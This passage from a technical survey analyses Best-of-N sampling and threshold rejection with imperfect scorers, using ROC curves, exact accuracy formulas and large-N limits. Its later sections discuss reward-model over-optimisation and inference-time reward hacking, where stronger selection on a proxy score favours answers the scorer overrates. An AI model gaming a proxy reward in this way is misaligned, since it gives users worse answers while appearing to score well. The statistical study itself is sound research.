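Continuous scores with the same AUROC can differ just as much. In the binormal model, which is standard in ROC analysis, correct and incorrect samples both have normally distributed scores, and the correct ones have a higher mean. Gneiting and Vogel give the AUROC as Φ(μ/√(1+σ²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, μ is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the correct scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the incorrect scores divided by that of the correct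 ones. Many pairs of μ and σ give an AUROC of 0.8, but the share of correct samples that reach a strict threshold varies between them. If the threshold is set so that only 1% of incorrect samples reach it, 12.8% of correct samples do when the two standard deviations are equal, and 41% do when the standard deviation of the correct scores is twice that of the incorrect ones.

If the incorrect scores have twice the standard deviation of the correct scores, only 0.3% of correct samples reach the threshold. At π = 0.3, the precision is 11%, compared with 30% from taking a single sample. The highest scores come mostly from the wider distribution, which here is that of the incorrect answers. A binormal ROC curve is concave only when the two standard deviations are equal.

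Statisticians sometimes measure a *partial* area instead, over a chosen range of F. For Best-of-N with large N, the relevant range is close to F = 0. Estimating the curve there takes many labelled samples, because few incorrect ones score high enough to fall in that range.

### Ranking and calibration

A scorer *discriminates* well if it ranks correct samples above incorrect ones. It is *calibrated* if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 70% of the samples scored 0.7 are correct. A scorer can have either property without the other. If every sample on a prompt with π = 0.3 scores 0.3, the scorer is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between samples. Dividing a good scorer's scores by ten ruins its calibration but leaves its ROC curve unchanged.

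Calibration also depends on π, although the ROC curve doesn't. In the running example, the calibrated values for the two scores would be 0.63 and 0.10. On a prompt with π = 0.05 and the same T and F, they would be 0.17 and 0.01.

Rescaling or shifting all the scores leaves the Best-of-N answer unchanged but moves a fixed threshold to a different point on the curve. Suppose the two scores in the running example are 0.9 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. If a new version of the scorer halves every score, no sample reaches 0.5 and threshold rejection never stops. If it adds 0.3 to every score instead, every sample passes and accuracy falls back to 30%.

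Language models used as scorers differ in how widely they spread their scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared several models scoring on a scale from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores across the range, while two Qwen3 models put most of theirs near 10. A threshold of 8 would therefore accept far more samples when a Qwen3 model does the scoring. Resetting the threshold could correct for that, but scores bunched near 10 also make the samples harder to rank.

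### Tied scores

If a scorer gives only a few possible marks, a threshold can reach only a few points on the ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues reach the points in between by adding a small random number to each score, too small to reverse the order of two different marks. A threshold that falls among the randomised versions of one mark then accepts a random fraction of the samples with that mark. As this fraction goes from 0 to 1, T and F move in a straight line from one point to the next. Best-of-N is unaffected because it already breaks ties at random.

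In the running example, accepting every high score and half of the low ones gives F = 0.6 and T = 0.9. Precision drops to 39%, and the average number of draws falls to 1.4. Accepting only half of the high scores gives F = 0.1 and T = 0.4. This doubles the average number of draws to 5.3 but leaves precision at 63%, because a random half of the high-scoring samples has, on average, the same share of correct answers as the full set.

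*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score, from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, compared with only 16% for the reference quality labels. Picking the response with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved.

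Asking GPT-5 to compare responses directly recovered some of the information lost when it scored them separately. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs of responses, Landesberg asked the model which response in each pair was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 deliberately easy ones, which inflate both shares. Where separate scores had tied but the reference labels differed, direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time.

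Averaging repeated marks is another remedy, because it allows more distinct scores. A whole-number mark from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, and the average of five such marks has 51. Averaging also reduces random variation between runs, which can be large. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the best models changed their rating about a quarter of the time.

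### One prompt or many

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Published AUROC figures often pool samples from many prompts, so a scorer can also raise its AUROC by giving higher scores to answers to easier prompts. Suppose one prompt has π = 0.9 and another has π = 0.1, and the scorer gives every answer to the first a high score and every answer to the second a low one. With equal numbers of samples from each prompt, 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones score high, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Within each prompt, all scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and Best-of-N does no better than a single sample.

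Real scorers show a milder version of this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed 22 attempts by a coding agent at each of 492 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified. A language model scored each patch without running it. The AUROC was 0.79 across all attempts pooled together and 0.75 within an issue. Issues that the agent solved more often also had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.59.

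Landesberg found a larger gap on the chatbot prompts. The correlation between scores and quality labels was 0.47 over all responses and 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. About 81% of the variation in the labels was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. The four responses to each prompt came from different models and system prompts, so the figures may not carry over exactly to repeated samples from one generator.

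### Stronger generators and false positives

The ROC curve depends on both the scorer and the generator. Replacing the generator changes the mistakes in the answers being scored, so F can change even if the scorer stays the same. Iyengar measured this on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with extended tests. The original, less thorough tests served as the scorer, and the extended tests determined which programs were correct. Incorrect programs passed the original tests 1.5% of the time when Vicuna-7B wrote them and 31% of the time when GPT-4o did. Across 17 models, F rose with single-attempt accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

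Iyengar presents this as a replication of *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). That paper reports that weaker models produce more false positives, measured as the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. This share is one minus precision and depends on π as well as F, so it can be higher for a weaker model even when F is lower. Suppose that a weak model has π = 0.1 and F = 0.015, a strong one has π = 0.9 and F = 0.31, and every correct program passes. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

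Language models that judge answers correct or incorrect show the same rise in F. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. As the generator became stronger, the checkers rejected far fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its correct ones. Problem difficulty mainly affected T, because checkers recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a case where the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the generator improved, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

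For reward models, which give a numerical score, Iyengar traced the effect to the threshold. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 16 of 19 reward models with a fixed threshold passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. Such a shift doesn't affect Best-of-N, but anyone using threshold rejection has to reset τ when the generator changes, which isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests because they have no threshold.

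This comparison covers two generators and one point on each curve, T = 0.9. That point is far from the origin, so the curves could still differ among the very highest scores, which are the ones Best-of-N selects when N is large.

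## How Best-of-N accuracy depends on N

On a given prompt, the base accuracy π and the scorer's ROC curve determine Best-of-N's accuracy at every N. Dorner and colleagues prove this with an exact formula. Two scorers with the same ROC curve on a prompt therefore give the same accuracy, even if one is a set of unit tests and the other a language model.

### The accuracy formula

At a threshold with false positive rate F, a single sample falls below the threshold with probability

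ψ(F) = (1−π)(1−F) + π(1−T(F)).

One term is the probability of drawing an incorrect sample that scores below the threshold, and the other is the probability of drawing a correct sample that scores below it. Their sum, ψ, is one minus the acceptance rate s. In the running example (π = 0.3, T = 0.8, F = 0.2), a threshold that accepts only high scores has ψ = 0.62.

The accuracy of Best-of-N is

1 − (1−π) · N · ∫ψ(F)^(N−1) dF,

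where the integral runs over F from 0 to 1. Everything after the first minus sign is the probability that the returned sample is incorrect.

To derive this, assume continuous scores and consider one sample in the batch, which is incorrect with probability 1−π. If it is incorrect, set the threshold at its score, so that F is the share of incorrect samples that score at least as high. Because this sample is itself a random incorrect one, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each of the other N−1 samples scores lower with probability ψ(F), so all of them do with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over F gives the integral, which is the probability that a given incorrect sample outscores the rest of the batch. Multiplying by 1−π gives the probability that a given sample is incorrect and wins. Only one sample can win, so the probability of an incorrect winner is N times this.

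In the running example at N = 4, the integral is 0.1598. The probability of returning an incorrect sample is 0.7 × 4 × 0.1598 = 0.447, so the accuracy is 0.553. With this scorer, each incorrect sample has a 16% chance of being selected and each correct one has a 46% chance, compared with 25% for every sample under random selection.

The accuracy can also be calculated directly from the correct samples. It equals N·π times the probability that a given correct sample scores higher than the other N − 1 samples, where π is the probability that a sample is correct. Iyengar states the result in this form.

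The derivation assumed that no two scores are equal. Dorner and colleagues show that the formula still holds for tied scores if straight lines join the points of the ROC curve. Drawing the curve as a staircase would treat every tie between a correct and an incorrect sample as if the incorrect one had scored higher. In the running example at N = 2, this would give an accuracy of 0.359 instead of the true 0.426.

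### Perfect, useless and misleading scorers

A perfect scorer has T = 1 at every F, so ψ(F) = (1−π)(1−F). The integral is then (1−π)^(N−1)/N, so the accuracy equals coverage, 1 − (1−π)^N.

If the scorer can't distinguish correct samples from incorrect ones, then T = F, so ψ(F) = 1−F and the integral is 1/N. The factor N cancels this, so accuracy is π no matter how many samples are drawn.

The worst possible scorer ranks every incorrect sample above every correct one. T is then zero until F reaches 1, and the formula gives π^N, the probability that all N samples are correct. At π = 0.3 and N = 4, accuracy therefore ranges from 0.008 to 0.760, depending on the scorer.

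Raising the ROC curve at any point lowers ψ there. So if one scorer's curve is at or above another's everywhere, the first scorer is at least as accurate at every N. When two curves cross, which scorer is more accurate can depend on N.

### Two samples

At N = 2 the formula reduces to simple counting. Both samples are correct with probability π², and Best-of-2 is then right whatever the scores. Exactly one is correct with probability 2π(1−π), and Best-of-2 is then right if the correct sample outscores the incorrect one. The chance of that is the AUROC, so the accuracy is

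π² + 2π(1−π) · AUROC.

The AUROC counts ties as half, which matches random tie-breaking. The running example has an AUROC of 0.8, so its Best-of-2 accuracy is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 0.426.

Subtracting π gives the improvement from the second sample, π(1−π)(2·AUROC − 1). The improvement is zero when the AUROC is 0.5 and negative when it is lower. For a given AUROC, it is largest at π = 0.5, where a perfect scorer adds 25 percentage points. A second sample adds little when the generator almost always or almost never solves the prompt, because the two samples are usually both right or both wrong.

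### Scores in bins

Most language-model scorers give a limited number of marks, and for these a sum can replace the integral. Let R_b be the probability that a single sample's mark is b or lower. The best mark in the batch is b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N, where R_(b−1) is the probability of a mark below b. This is the same expression as the one for the probability of each output. Given that the best mark is b, the returned sample is correct as often as any sample with that mark, a share written here as c_b. Iyengar proves that the accuracy is

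Σ (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · c_b,

summed over all marks.

The running example has two marks. A sample scores low with probability 0.62, and 9.7% of low-scoring samples are correct. Among high-scoring samples 63.2% are correct. At N = 4, all four samples score low with probability 0.62^4 = 0.148, so the accuracy is 0.148 × 0.097 + 0.852 × 0.632 = 0.553, which agrees with the integral. Other values of N work the same way:

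| N | Chance of at least one high score | Best-of-N accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy ÷ coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.426 | 0.510 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.852 | 0.553 | 0.760 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.942 | 0.66 |

The last column is the chance that the scorer picks a correct sample when the batch contains one. Iyengar splits accuracy into the same two factors, the chance that the batch contains a correct sample and the chance of selecting it. In this example, coverage more than triples when N goes from 1 to 8, but accuracy only about doubles.

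### Why AUROC is not enough for larger batches

The N = 2 formula contains the integral of ψ. Because ψ is linear in T, this integral depends on the curve only through the area under it. The N = 3 formula contains the integral of ψ², which includes a T² term, so its value can differ between curves with the same area.

The three two-valued scorers compared earlier, all with an AUROC of 0.8, show how much this matters at π = 0.3:

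| Scorer | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (T = 0.8, F = 0.2) | 0.300 | 0.426 | 0.553 | 0.620 |
| Never accepts an incorrect sample (T = 0.6, F = 0) | 0.300 | 0.426 | 0.614 | 0.826 |
| Never rejects a correct sample (T = 1, F = 0.4) | 0.300 | 0.426 | 0.501 | 0.517 |

Measuring accuracy with one or two samples on this prompt cannot distinguish these scorers, but at N = 8 their accuracies differ by up to 31 percentage points. A scorer with a lower AUROC can also be more accurate at larger N. With T = 0.5 and F = 0, the AUROC is 0.75 and accuracy at N = 2 is only 0.405, but accuracy at N = 8 is 0.776, compared with 0.620 for the running example.

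AUROC measures how often a correct sample is chosen over one incorrect sample. In a larger batch, a correct sample may have to be chosen over several incorrect ones, which is harder. If a batch of four contains one correct sample, that sample is chosen with probability 0.62 in the running example, 0.70 with the scorer that never accepts an incorrect sample, and 0.54 with the scorer that never rejects a correct sample.

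Dorner and colleagues' own derivation goes through these group comparisons. They condition on how many of the N samples are correct, find the chance that a correct one wins in each case, and average over the cases. For the running example at N = 4:

| Correct samples in the batch | Probability | Chance that a correct one wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.616 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.832 |
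| 3 | 0.076 | 0.936 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 1 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives 0.553 again. For k incorrect and p correct samples, the last column is

k · ∫(1 − (1−T(F))^p) · (1−F)^(k−1) dF,

which is the AUROC when k = p = 1.

Dorner and colleagues credit the idea to Scherlis's (2021) blog post *A generalization of ROC AUC for binary classifiers*, which defines variants of AUROC that compare one item of one class with several of the other, or several of each. Each variant is a weighted integral over the region under the ROC curve. Comparing one correct sample with many incorrect ones puts most of the weight near F = 0, where the threshold is strict.

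The same shift happens in the accuracy formula, because raising ψ to a higher power gives more relative weight to the values near F = 0, where ψ is largest. In the running example, one in five incorrect samples scores high. These samples account for 40% of Best-of-N's errors at N = 2, 70% at N = 4 and 95% at N = 8.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that language models judging the work of research agents were worse at picking a verified run from a set that also contained four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring it above a single flawed one. The drop was smaller when the judges compared final reports, which the paper attributes to reports being more compact and easier to compare. Some drop is unavoidable with an imperfect judge, since every added alternative is another chance for a wrong run to score highest. The size of the drop depends on the judge's whole ROC curve and can't be calculated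 from its accuracy on pairs.

### Why concavity keeps accuracy from falling

Dorner and colleagues showed that if the ROC curve is concave, Best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows. A step in Iyengar's proof gives a short argument for this. Given the highest score in a batch, the returned sample is as likely to be correct as any sample with that score. Accuracy is therefore the average of this probability over the distribution of the highest score. Adding a sample to a batch never lowers its highest score. When the curve is concave, a higher score never makes correctness less likely, so the average can't fall.

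The guarantee applies to the average over batches, so an extra sample can still make the selected answer worse in a particular batch. In the running example, adding a second sample replaces an incorrect answer with a correct one 16.8% of the time and a correct answer with an incorrect one 4.2% of the time. The difference is the 12.6-point gain in accuracy from N = 1 to N = 2.

Rearranging the sum over marks also shows how fast accuracy rises. Accuracy equals the share of correct samples at the top mark, minus a term for each lower mark b:

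(c_(b+1) − c_b) · R_b^N,

where c_(b+1) is the share correct at the next mark up. For the running example, this gives

accuracy = 0.632 − 0.535 × 0.62^N.

When a higher mark always means a better chance of being correct, every subtracted term is positive and shrinks as N grows, so accuracy rises. Each additional sample raises accuracy by no more than the one before. In the running example, the second, third and fourth samples add 12.6, 7.8 and 4.8 percentage points, and each gain is 62% of the previous one.

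Dorner and colleagues' proof uses an equivalent form. For any concave curve made of straight segments, they write the probability of an incorrect answer as

(1−π) · Σ w_i · x_i^(N−1),

where the weights w_i are positive and add up to 1 and no x_i exceeds 1. For the running example this is 0.7 × (0.526 + 0.474 × 0.62^(N−1)). No term of this kind can increase with N. They then extend the result to smooth concave curves by approximating them with straight segments. The theorem also works in reverse. Any choice of weights and x_i that satisfies these conditions, and for which the sum of w_i/x_i is at most 1/(1−π), comes from some scorer with a concave ROC curve.

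The shape of the curve varies with the scorer in practice too. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on a model's own correct and incorrect solutions. With 7-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on grade-school mathematics and simple programming problems levelled off at about 16 samples. A verifier trained on the same data with an older method did poorly at choosing among more than four samples on the mathematics problems. These results are averages over many problems, whereas the formula describes one, but if every problem's ROC curve is concave, average accuracy can't fall as N grows either.

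A concave ROC curve is sufficient, but not necessary, for accuracy never to fall as N grows. Suppose a scorer gives its lowest mark to 1% of samples, its middle mark to 49% and its highest mark to 50%, and that 20%, 10% and 90% of the samples in these groups, respectively, are correct. The curve is not concave, because samples with the lowest mark are more often correct than those with the middle mark. Accuracy still rises with every increase in N, because so few samples get the lowest mark. Over-optimisation is a fall in true quality as selection on an imperfect score becomes stronger. When answers are simply right or wrong, it is possible only if the ROC curve is not concave.

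### Estimating accuracy from stored samples

Anyone with a pool of scored samples whose correctness is known can estimate Best-of-N accuracy without working out the ROC curve. Hosseini and colleagues do this with the pool weights from the section on output distributions, taking correctness as the property to average. With the K stored samples sorted from highest score to lowest, the estimate is the share of all possible batches that a correct sample wins:

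Σ y_j · (K−j choose N−1) / (K choose N),

where y_j is 1 if the sample at rank j is correct and 0 otherwise.

With six stored samples, the counts are:

| Rank | Score | Correct | Batches of 2 won | Batches of 3 won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | No | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | No | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | No | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for N = 1 is the share of correct samples, 2/6, or 0.333. For N = 2, there are 15 possible pairs, and the selected sample is correct in 5 + 3 = 8 of them, so the estimate is 8/15, or 0.533. For N = 3, the estimate is 13/20, or 0.65.

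Earlier work on verifiers instead ran Best-of-N several times and averaged the results, which Hosseini and colleagues note takes a lot of compute and can have high variance. Suppose we have 128 samples for the running example and want the accuracy at N = 4. Splitting them into 32 batches of four gives 32 results, each right or wrong, and their average has a standard error of about 0.09. Applying the formula to the same samples uses all 10.7 million possible batches of four and reduces the standard error to about 0.06. The same 128 samples can also be used to estimate the accuracy at N = 64, where 32 separate runs would need 2,048 samples.

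The estimate is unbiased because any N samples from the pool are N independent draws from the generator. Putting the pool's ROC curve into the integral formula introduces a small bias, because this treats the pool as the generator. A batch can then contain the same stored sample twice, which makes it effectively smaller. For the six samples above, the formula gives 0.5 at N = 2 instead of 0.533. The bias is negligible when the pool is large enough to make repeats rare. Dorner and colleagues tested their formula with 1,000 samples per question, which is large enough for moderate N.

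Hosseini and colleagues describe their estimate as having no variance, but this is true only for a fixed pool of K samples. A new pool would give a different estimate, especially when N is close to K. The top-ranked sample is selected in a fraction N/K of all batches, so when they estimated Best-of-64 from 128 samples per problem, half of each problem's estimate depended on whether one sample was correct. Averaging over a large test set reduces this noise.

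The formula assumes that no scores are tied, so when there are ties, the estimate can depend on the order in which the tied samples are listed. Hosseini and colleagues' worked example has ten samples and N = 4, including a correct and an incorrect sample that both score 0.2. The estimate is 0.681 if the incorrect one is listed first and 0.710 if the correct one is. Assigning each tied sample the average of the tied weights, which matches random tie-breaking, gives 0.695.

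## What happens to accuracy when N is large

As N grows, Best-of-N's accuracy approaches the fraction of the scorer's top-ranked answers that are correct, regardless of how well the scorer ranks the rest. That fraction can be anything from 0 to 1, and accuracy at small N may predict it poorly.

### The limit

Let T'(0) be the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that, if the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, the accuracy of Best-of-N tends to

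T'(0)·π / (T'(0)·π + 1 − π).

The accuracy of threshold rejection approaches the same limit as the threshold rises. This accuracy is the precision, which depends on the threshold only through T/F, and T/F tends to T'(0) as F falls to zero.

For Best-of-N, the limit follows from the integral formula for the probability of an error, (1−π)·N·∫ψ(F)^(N−1) dF. When N is large, only values of F close to zero contribute, because ψ is largest there. Near zero, ψ(F) is about 1 − cF, where c = πT'(0) + 1 − π. N times the integral of (1 − cF)^(N−1) tends to 1/c, so the probability of an error tends to (1−π)/c and accuracy tends to 1 − (1−π)/c.

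In the running example, the slope at the origin is 4, so the limit is 1.2/1.9, or 63%, and Best-of-8 is within about a percentage point of it. When a scorer gives only a few distinct scores, the limit is the precision of the highest score that any sample receives, as Iyengar also proves. A slope of 1 at the origin gives a limit of π, which is no better than a single sample, and a slope of zero gives a limit of zero. Hard prompts need a very steep slope for a high limit. A limit of 90% requires a slope of 21 when π = 0.3 and 171 when π = 0.05.

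Dorner and colleagues suggest that an imperfect scorer may limit reinforcement learning in the same way as it limits resampling. In the training they analyze, answers that reach a threshold get a reward of 1, all others get 0, and the model is penalized for moving away from the original generator. They prove that, as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible model has exactly the output distribution of threshold rejection.

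### When some correct answers outscore every wrong one

The ROC curve can also start above the origin, with T(0) > 0. A share T(0) of the correct samples then scores higher than every incorrect one, and Best-of-N is right whenever the batch contains such a sample. The batch contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − π·T(0))^N, so accuracy tends to 1 as N grows.

For example, at π = 0.3, the Best-of-N accuracy of the scorer with T = 0.6 and F = 0 from the earlier comparison rises from 0.826 at N = 8 to 0.964 at N = 16 and 0.999 at N = 32.

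If T(0) is small, accuracy may not approach 1 until N is very large. For example, with T(0) = 0.01 and π = 0.3, only three samples in a thousand are certain to beat every wrong answer. The probability that a batch contains at least one of them is 26% for 100 samples and 95% for 1,000.

### Normal scores and other tails

In the binormal model, the limit of accuracy as N grows depends on the spreads of the correct and incorrect score distributions. If the spreads are equal, the odds that a sample is correct keep growing with its score, and accuracy tends to 1. If the incorrect scores are more spread out, accuracy tends to 0.

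The table gives the chance that a sample with a given score is correct when π = 0.3. Both scorers have an AUROC of 0.8.

| Score, in standard deviations of the wrong answers' scores above their average | Equal spreads | Wrong answers twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 58% |
| 2 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% |
| 4 | 96% | below 0.1% |

At one standard deviation, the scorer in the last column is the better of the two. The order reverses further up.

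*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats Best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct sample and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The scorer's AUROC determines whether a second sample improves accuracy, and the upper tails of the two score distributions determine accuracy at large N. A scorer with an AUROC above 0.5 and a wider spread of scores for wrong answers therefore raises accuracy at first and then lowers it. Conversely, a scorer that is worse than chance at ranking correct-incorrect pairs but reliable among the highest scores lowers accuracy at N = 2 and raises it at larger N.

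For normal scores, Yano and colleagues estimate the N at which the best incorrect sample catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ),

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. This is only a rough scale, not the exact peak of accuracy, and it ignores π. With an AUROC of 0.8, n* is about 6 if the wrong answers' standard deviation is twice that of the correct ones, about 100 if it is 50% larger, and about 2.4 billion if it is 20% larger. Accuracy tends to zero in all three cases, but in the last one nobody would ever draw enough samples to notice.

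Even when the limit is 1, accuracy approaches it slowly if the scorer is imperfect. The gap between coverage and 1 shrinks exponentially, as (1−π)^N. When the spreads are equal, the error in Yano and colleagues' formula shrinks roughly like e^(−d·√(2 log N)), where d is the difference between the means in standard deviations. This is slower than N^(−c) for any fixed c > 0.

Gui and colleagues consider scores that equal the true quality plus independent random error. For right-or-wrong answers, normal error gives the equal-spread case above. With Laplace error, whose tails shrink exponentially, the odds level off because beyond a certain point a higher score is no further evidence of correctness. If true quality is 0 or 1 and the Laplace error has a scale of 0.72, the slope at the origin is about 4, which gives the running example's limit of 63%. With still heavier tails, such as those of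 Student's t distribution, an extreme score is almost always due to a large error, so the slope tends to 1 and accuracy returns to π.

That return can occur at values of N far larger than anyone tests. In simulations with N up to 512, Gui and colleagues found that average quality clearly declined for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although the theoretical limit is the same.

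### Accuracy that rises and then falls

A small change to the running example shows how a decline happens. Suppose that the scorer splits its high scores into a middle bin and a top bin, and that only wrong answers reach the top one:

| Bin | Correct | Wrong | Chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Middle | 0.24 | 0.09 | 73% |
| Low | 0.06 | 0.56 | 10% |

The two middle columns give shares of all samples. The slope at the origin is now zero, so accuracy tends to zero as N grows, instead of to 63%. The AUROC falls only from 0.80 to 0.77.

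A sample falls in the low bin with probability 0.62, and in the low or middle bin with probability 0.95. The sum over marks from the previous section therefore gives

accuracy = 0.727 × 0.95^N − 0.630 × 0.62^N.

| N | Batch contains a top-bin sample | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 34% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.32 | 0.997 |

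Accuracy peaks at 0.505 when N = 5. Up to that point, an extra sample mostly replaces a low-bin answer with a middle-bin one. Beyond it, few batches lack a middle-bin sample, so another sample mainly adds a chance of a top-bin error. From N = 18 onwards, Best-of-N is less accurate than a single sample, even though nearly every batch contains a correct answer. Threshold rejection can avoid this decline by accepting samples from both the middle and top bins.

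The chance that a sample is correct can rise and fall as its score quantile increases. Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, Best-of-N accuracy changes direction no more often than this chance does. In the three-bin example, the chance rises from 10% to 73% and then drops to zero, so accuracy also has a single peak. When there is a single peak, no larger N will do better once an extra sample stops helping.

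### Over-optimisation of learned reward models

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used a proxy to select answers and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

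As N grew, the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence of Best-of-N from the generator, the curve that fitted the results was

gold reward = d·(α − β·d),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and the generator's average gold reward counts as zero. The peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Because divergence grows only logarithmically with N, the decline can take a long time. By the standard KL formula, a curve that peaks at N = 19 returns to its starting level at about N = 8,100. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance.

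Gao and colleagues also explain why ordinary noise cannot by itself cause the fall in gold reward. If the proxy score were the gold reward plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold reward. The fall therefore implies that the errors in the proxy score have some other distribution or depend on the answer.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that Best-of-N reached grew roughly as √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the growth is less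 certain than its slowness.

How often accuracy falls in practice depends on the scorer and the task. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any reward model that was given both the question and the answer. When one of these models was given only the answers to MATH-500 problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder removed the clear decline, so the missing information alone did not cause it.

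*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall in accuracy as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes Best-of-N. This isn't true for every scorer, because accuracy never falls if the scorer's ROC curve is concave.

### A bound based on squared error, and a more cautious rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a scorer's quality by its mean squared error, ε². This is the average squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's own samples, with both on the same scale. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and N is large enough, they prove that the average quality lost, compared with a chosen better way of answering, is at most a constant times

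C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

C measures how far the generator's distribution is from that better way of answering. The first term falls as N grows, because larger batches are more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises, because selection favours answers that the scorer overrates.

The second term follows from the N-fold cap. Best-of-N multiplies each output's probability by a factor that averages 1 over the generator's samples and never exceeds N, so the factor's mean square is at most N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the selected answers is then at most √N·ε.

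Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case loss is of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

This kind of bound is less informative than the ROC curve when answers are either right or wrong. Rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which answer Best-of-N selects. Squared error also doesn't distinguish errors at the top of the ranking from errors lower down. If the bins in the three-bin example score 0, 0.8 and 1, then ε² is 0.18 and the second term is already 0.94 at N = 5, where accuracy peaks. Huang and colleagues note that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

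Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score counts. It gives each sample the weight

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution, and λ is chosen so that the average weight over the generator's samples is 1. The method estimates λ from a batch of samples and then applies classical rejection sampling, accepting each sample with a probability proportional to its weight. Samples below λ have no chance, and above λ the chance rises in a straight line. N now affects only how accurately the method carries this out, so drawing more samples doesn't push the choice further into the tail.

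With the same scores in the three-bin example and β = 0.2, λ is 0.3. The weights are 0 for the low bin, 2.5 for the middle one and 3.5 for the top one. Accuracy is 0.24 × 2.5 = 60%, which is higher than Best-of-N reaches at any N. But with β = 0.01, λ rises to 0.8, only top-bin samples have weight, and accuracy is zero.

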